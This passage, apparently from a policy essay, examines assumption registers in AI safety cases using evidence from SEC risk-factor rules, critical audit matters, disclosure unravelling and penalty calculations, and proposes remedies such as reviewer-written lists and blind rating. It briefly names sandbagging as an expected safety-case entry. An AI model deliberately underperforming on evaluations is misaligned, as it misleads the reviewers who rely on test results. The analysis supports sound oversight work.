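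In 2020 the SEC tried to reverse the trend by changing its rules to address "increasingly lengthy and generic" lists of risk factors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024). Eichenberger and Zelichov report in *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk for Companies* that the number and length of risk factors have increased since then, so an instruction to be brief was evidently not enough. The reform may not be to blame for the increase, because companies also have new risks to report. In 2024, a fifth of the large companies in the Forum's analysis listed three or more risks related to AI.

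This evidence applies to safety reviewers better than the evidence about consumers, since judges and SEC staff read documents as part of their job. The main difference is that judges and SEC staff mostly decide whether a warning was adequate, not whether the business is safe. A safety reviewer who approves a system has a stronger reason to care which entry is critical. Specific entries also seem to help experts. Earlier research cited in the same study found that financial analysts assessed a company's underlying risk better when its risk factors were more specific.

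### When the reviewer writes the list

Auditors of large American companies have had to list "critical audit matters" in their reports since 2019, and auditors of most smaller listed companies since late 2020. These matters are material to the accounts and required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement from the auditor. Many concern estimates, such as what a long contract will eventually cost, so they resemble load-bearing assumptions. The list is short, and the auditor writes it rather than the company, which should rule out most of the ways a drafter could bury a premise.

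The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), studied the results in *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022), using interviews, statistical analysis, and surveys of investors and auditors. At large companies, the average number of critical audit matters per audit report fell from 1.69 in the first year to 1.43 in the third. Of the 53 investors who completed the survey, 57% had seen a critical audit matter, up from 31% of respondents two years earlier. Most of those who had read critical audit matters used them to identify risks, but the PCAOB found no evidence that share prices responded on average.

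The lists had more effect on the companies. About a quarter of the audit partners surveyed said that a company had changed its disclosures because of them, usually by adding detail or adjusting the wording. Burke and colleagues (2023) compared changes in financial statements and also found that companies rewrote the relevant footnotes in anticipation of the lists, according to the American Accounting Association's *Unveiling the Impact of the U.S. Critical Audit Matter Disclosure Requirement*. The matters listed mostly repeated what the market already knew, but the association's *Summary of Paper* adds that unexpected ones could provoke a negative reaction.

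However, only 3% of partners on large audits, and fewer than 1% on smaller ones, said the requirement had led them to change their own audit procedures in the first year. Having to list a difficult judgement apparently did not make auditors check it more carefully, perhaps because they were already checking it.

Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters*, reports that PCAOB's investor advisers found the listed topics too routine and wanted auditors to disclose what they had found, which auditors rarely do. The advisers praised an unusually specific entry on Boeing's cost estimates for fixed-price contracts. British auditors more often give figures and conclusions. A pension fund manager who had nominated one of the British entries told the advisers that the American entries seemed to serve management. PCAOB staff report many deficiencies in how auditors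 choose, describe and document these matters in *Audit Focus*. PCAOB now plans another review because opinions differ about how useful the matters are, according to its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

The same two effects could occur in safety cases. A drafter who knows that the reviewer will write a list has a reason to deal with the obvious entries beforehand. But the reviewer's list may also shrink and become routine, especially if the drafter's employer pays the reviewer, as companies pay their auditors. The market's lack of response matters less here, because thousands of investors may already know what a report contains, while a safety case may have only a few outside readers.

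### When silence gives a premise away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that people may disclose bad news even when no law requires it, if others can check what they say. Suppose five developers each know the margin between their model's best score and the score at which their safety argument fails. The margins are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, and a reviewer can verify any margin a developer reports.

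If all five said nothing, the reviewer would assume the average, which is 6, so the developers with 8 and 10 do better by reporting. The reviewer then knows that the silent developers have 2, 4 or 6, and assumes 4, so the developer with 6 reports as well. The assumed margin falls to 3, and the developer with 4 reports. Only the developer with 2 is still silent, so the reviewer knows its margin without a report. Economists call this unravelling.

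It depends on the reviewer being sure that every developer knows its own margin. Suppose instead that, at each margin, there is a 50% chance that the developer never measured it. Some silent developers then have nothing to report, and the reviewer has to assume an average for the whole silent group:

(0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 6) / (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2) ≈ 5.1

The first term in the numerator stands for developers who don't know their margins, which add up to 30 across the five cases. The second stands for those who know they have 2 or 4 points and stay silent. A developer with 4 points now gains by staying silent, because the reviewer assumes about 5.1. Developers who don't know their margins make it easier for others to hide low ones, so a regulator who wants the margin disclosed should require developers to measure it. Requiring them only to list known assumptions would reward them for not looking.

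Importance ratings weaken the result further because nobody can verify them. Reviewers can check Model M's score with 200 attempts against a test report, but they have no record to confirm that confidence in the top claim would fall only to 95%, rather than to 30%, if A2 were false. A drafter can write "low" as easily for a critical assumption as for a minor one. If reviewers believed low ratings, drafters with critical assumptions would use them too, and reviewers could no longer learn anything from the rating. A drafter can make a rating more credible by tying it to a measurement, for example "With the best public tools, the score rises to 24%".

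Unravelling works better with experts than with consumers, because the reader has to notice what is missing. Someone who has reviewed ten cyber safety cases will expect an entry on sandbagging and can ask why there isn't one. But even an expert may not know to look for a premise that is specific to one system.

### Six remedies

Ranking entries by their effect on the top claim, using the measure of load given earlier, shows reviewers where to start. A reviewer who investigates the top eight of eighty entries will certainly reach the critical one if the drafter ranked honestly, but will certainly miss it if the drafter marked it low, and would then have done better choosing eight at random. Investigating the top five and three of the other 75 at random would catch a demoted entry only 4% of the time. The reviewer would do better to rate all eighty before seeing the drafter's ratings, and then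 investigate the largest disagreements. This counters false ratings with little effort, but it does not solve the problem of vague wording.

A limit on length would directly restrict padding. The drafter could be required to name the five assumptions most likely to defeat the top claim and put the rest in an annex. A critical premise in the annex would then be evidence of poor judgement or concealment. The SEC has a milder rule, under which companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors must add a two-page summary, as the American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* explains. The falling number of critical audit matters suggests that a short list also needs protection against becoming too short. American auditors must document, for each material matter they had to raise with the company's audit committee, whether it was critical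 and why. A drafter could similarly record why each assumption that narrowly missed the top five was left out, and a reviewer could read those reasons first.

The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has suggested moving general risks out of company reports and into a shared repository, which companies could refer to instead of repeating the risks themselves (Mondaq, *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*). A shared list of routine assumptions would shorten safety registers too, but a critical assumption could go unexamined there. In the case of the 737 MAX, the assumption about pilots' response times was common to the whole industry, so it would probably have gone into the shared list, where nobody working on MCAS would have had a reason to look at it again.

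The best defence against relabelling and omission is to have the reviewer add entries, because the drafter doesn't control what the reviewer writes. METR did this when it sent Anthropic its own checklist of assumptions. The reviewer should list assumptions from the argument before opening the drafter's register, since anyone who has read eighty entries will tend to think in the drafter's terms. This takes expert time and depends on how well reviewers can find unstated premises. The small overlap between what Greenwell's two reviewers found suggests that one person's list will be far from complete.

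Requiring a named person to sign the register makes that person responsible for omissions. The signed statement should be something like "I know of no other assumption that would defeat the top claim if it were false", which a person can say truthfully and an email might later contradict. Nobody can honestly claim that "this register is complete", so people will learn to sign that wording without thinking. A senior signatory will know little about individual tests, so the leaders of the testing teams should sign for their own parts. Nervous signatories will ask for more entries, so signatures work best alongside a limit on the length of the main list.

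Penalties for omission have the same side effect, as the growth of risk factors suggests, and they depend heavily on detection. Suppose an honest rating for A2 would delay Model M at a cost of $2 million. If a developer that marks A2 low has only a 4% chance of getting caught, and would then suffer the delay as well as a penalty F, honesty is the cheaper choice only if

0.04 × (2 + F) > 2

with F in millions of dollars. The penalty therefore has to exceed $48 million. If blind rating by the reviewer raised the chance of detection to 50%, a penalty above $2 million would be enough. Money spent on better review may therefore deter more than a larger fine. A penalty should also apply only to assumptions that the drafter knew to be critical, and it should cover burying an assumption in the list as well as leaving it out. Otherwise drafters will simply list everything.

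Software can check the register against the full argument, confirming that each assumption in the diagram has an entry and listing entries deleted, reworded or downgraded since the last version. If entries state their effect in points, it can add up those that draw on the same margin. For the split version of A2, it would report a total of 12 points against a margin of ten, which the drafter hoped to hide. A language model could also list the assumptions in the argument without seeing the register, and a person could then investigate any differences. However, drafters can run the same checks before they submit and reword entries until the checks find nothing. The checks take little enough effort to be worth running, but they can't replace a reviewer who is trying to prove the argument wrong.

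### What the requirement costs

A register need not directly add much work or expense. Audit partners at large companies reported that critical audit matters took about 1.1% of audit hours in the second year. Setup took more work, with the four largest accounting firms spending an average of 26,300 hours each through April 2021, not counting training. Smaller companies' audit fees rose by about 3%. Nuclear operators and large AI developers could easily absorb comparable costs, but a small supplier might struggle.

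Box-ticking is a greater worry, because a register with the right headings can look finished before anyone has thought about the system. According to the study of 144 lawsuits, a director at one of the big accounting firms said that the firm keeps a database of companies' risk factors and uses it to help clients prepare their own. The firm also keeps the SEC's comment letters to predict which disclosures will attract one. Consultants could soon offer the same service for safety registers. The resulting register would satisfy a reviewer who checks the form, but it would list the assumptions of a typical system rather than those of the system under review.

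Lawyers may also discourage candour. If an engineer writes "10% chance of being false" beside a load-bearing assumption, a plaintiff can quote it after an accident. For American companies, Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* warns that a risk factor that could apply to any company gives inadequate protection, and that a risk disclosure can sometimes itself be an actionable misrepresentation. Investors may punish openness too. According to *Unintended Effects of Critical Audit Matters* (2024), Klevak, Livnat and colleagues found that companies with more extensive critical audit matters had lower returns and more volatile shares. These companies may have been riskier, in which case investors were right to react.

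Fears about candour can be exaggerated. PCAOB found no sign that auditors and audit committees talked less freely after critical audit matters became compulsory, as some people had predicted. In fact, 41% of partners on large audits said that communication had improved, though they were describing their own conduct to their regulator. A safety regulator could reduce the risk of less candour by keeping registers confidential and protecting good-faith entries from use in lawsuits. But confidentiality would hide the assumptions from the public, and legal protection could reward padding, as it seems to have done for risk factors, unless it covered only specific entries in the short list.

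The most serious risk is false assurance. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that American courts can strike out an oppressive contract term if the seller hid it, but that a formally correct disclosure can defeat the customer's claim that it was hidden. They also suspect that lawmakers who require disclosure feel they have solved the problem and don't look for a better solution. A register could have both effects. After an accident, the developer could argue that the reviewer had accepted an assumption because it was in the register. A regulator might also see eighty entries, each with an owner and a status, and decide it didn't need to pay for independent tests.

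A rule could state that listing an assumption does not transfer responsibility for it, and require reviewers to record a reason for each entry they accept. The customer could also test the process by adding, with the drafter's cooperation, a plausible but false critical assumption to a few registers and counting how many reviewers objected before approval. If most reviewers missed it, a signed register would be little evidence that anyone had examined its assumptions.
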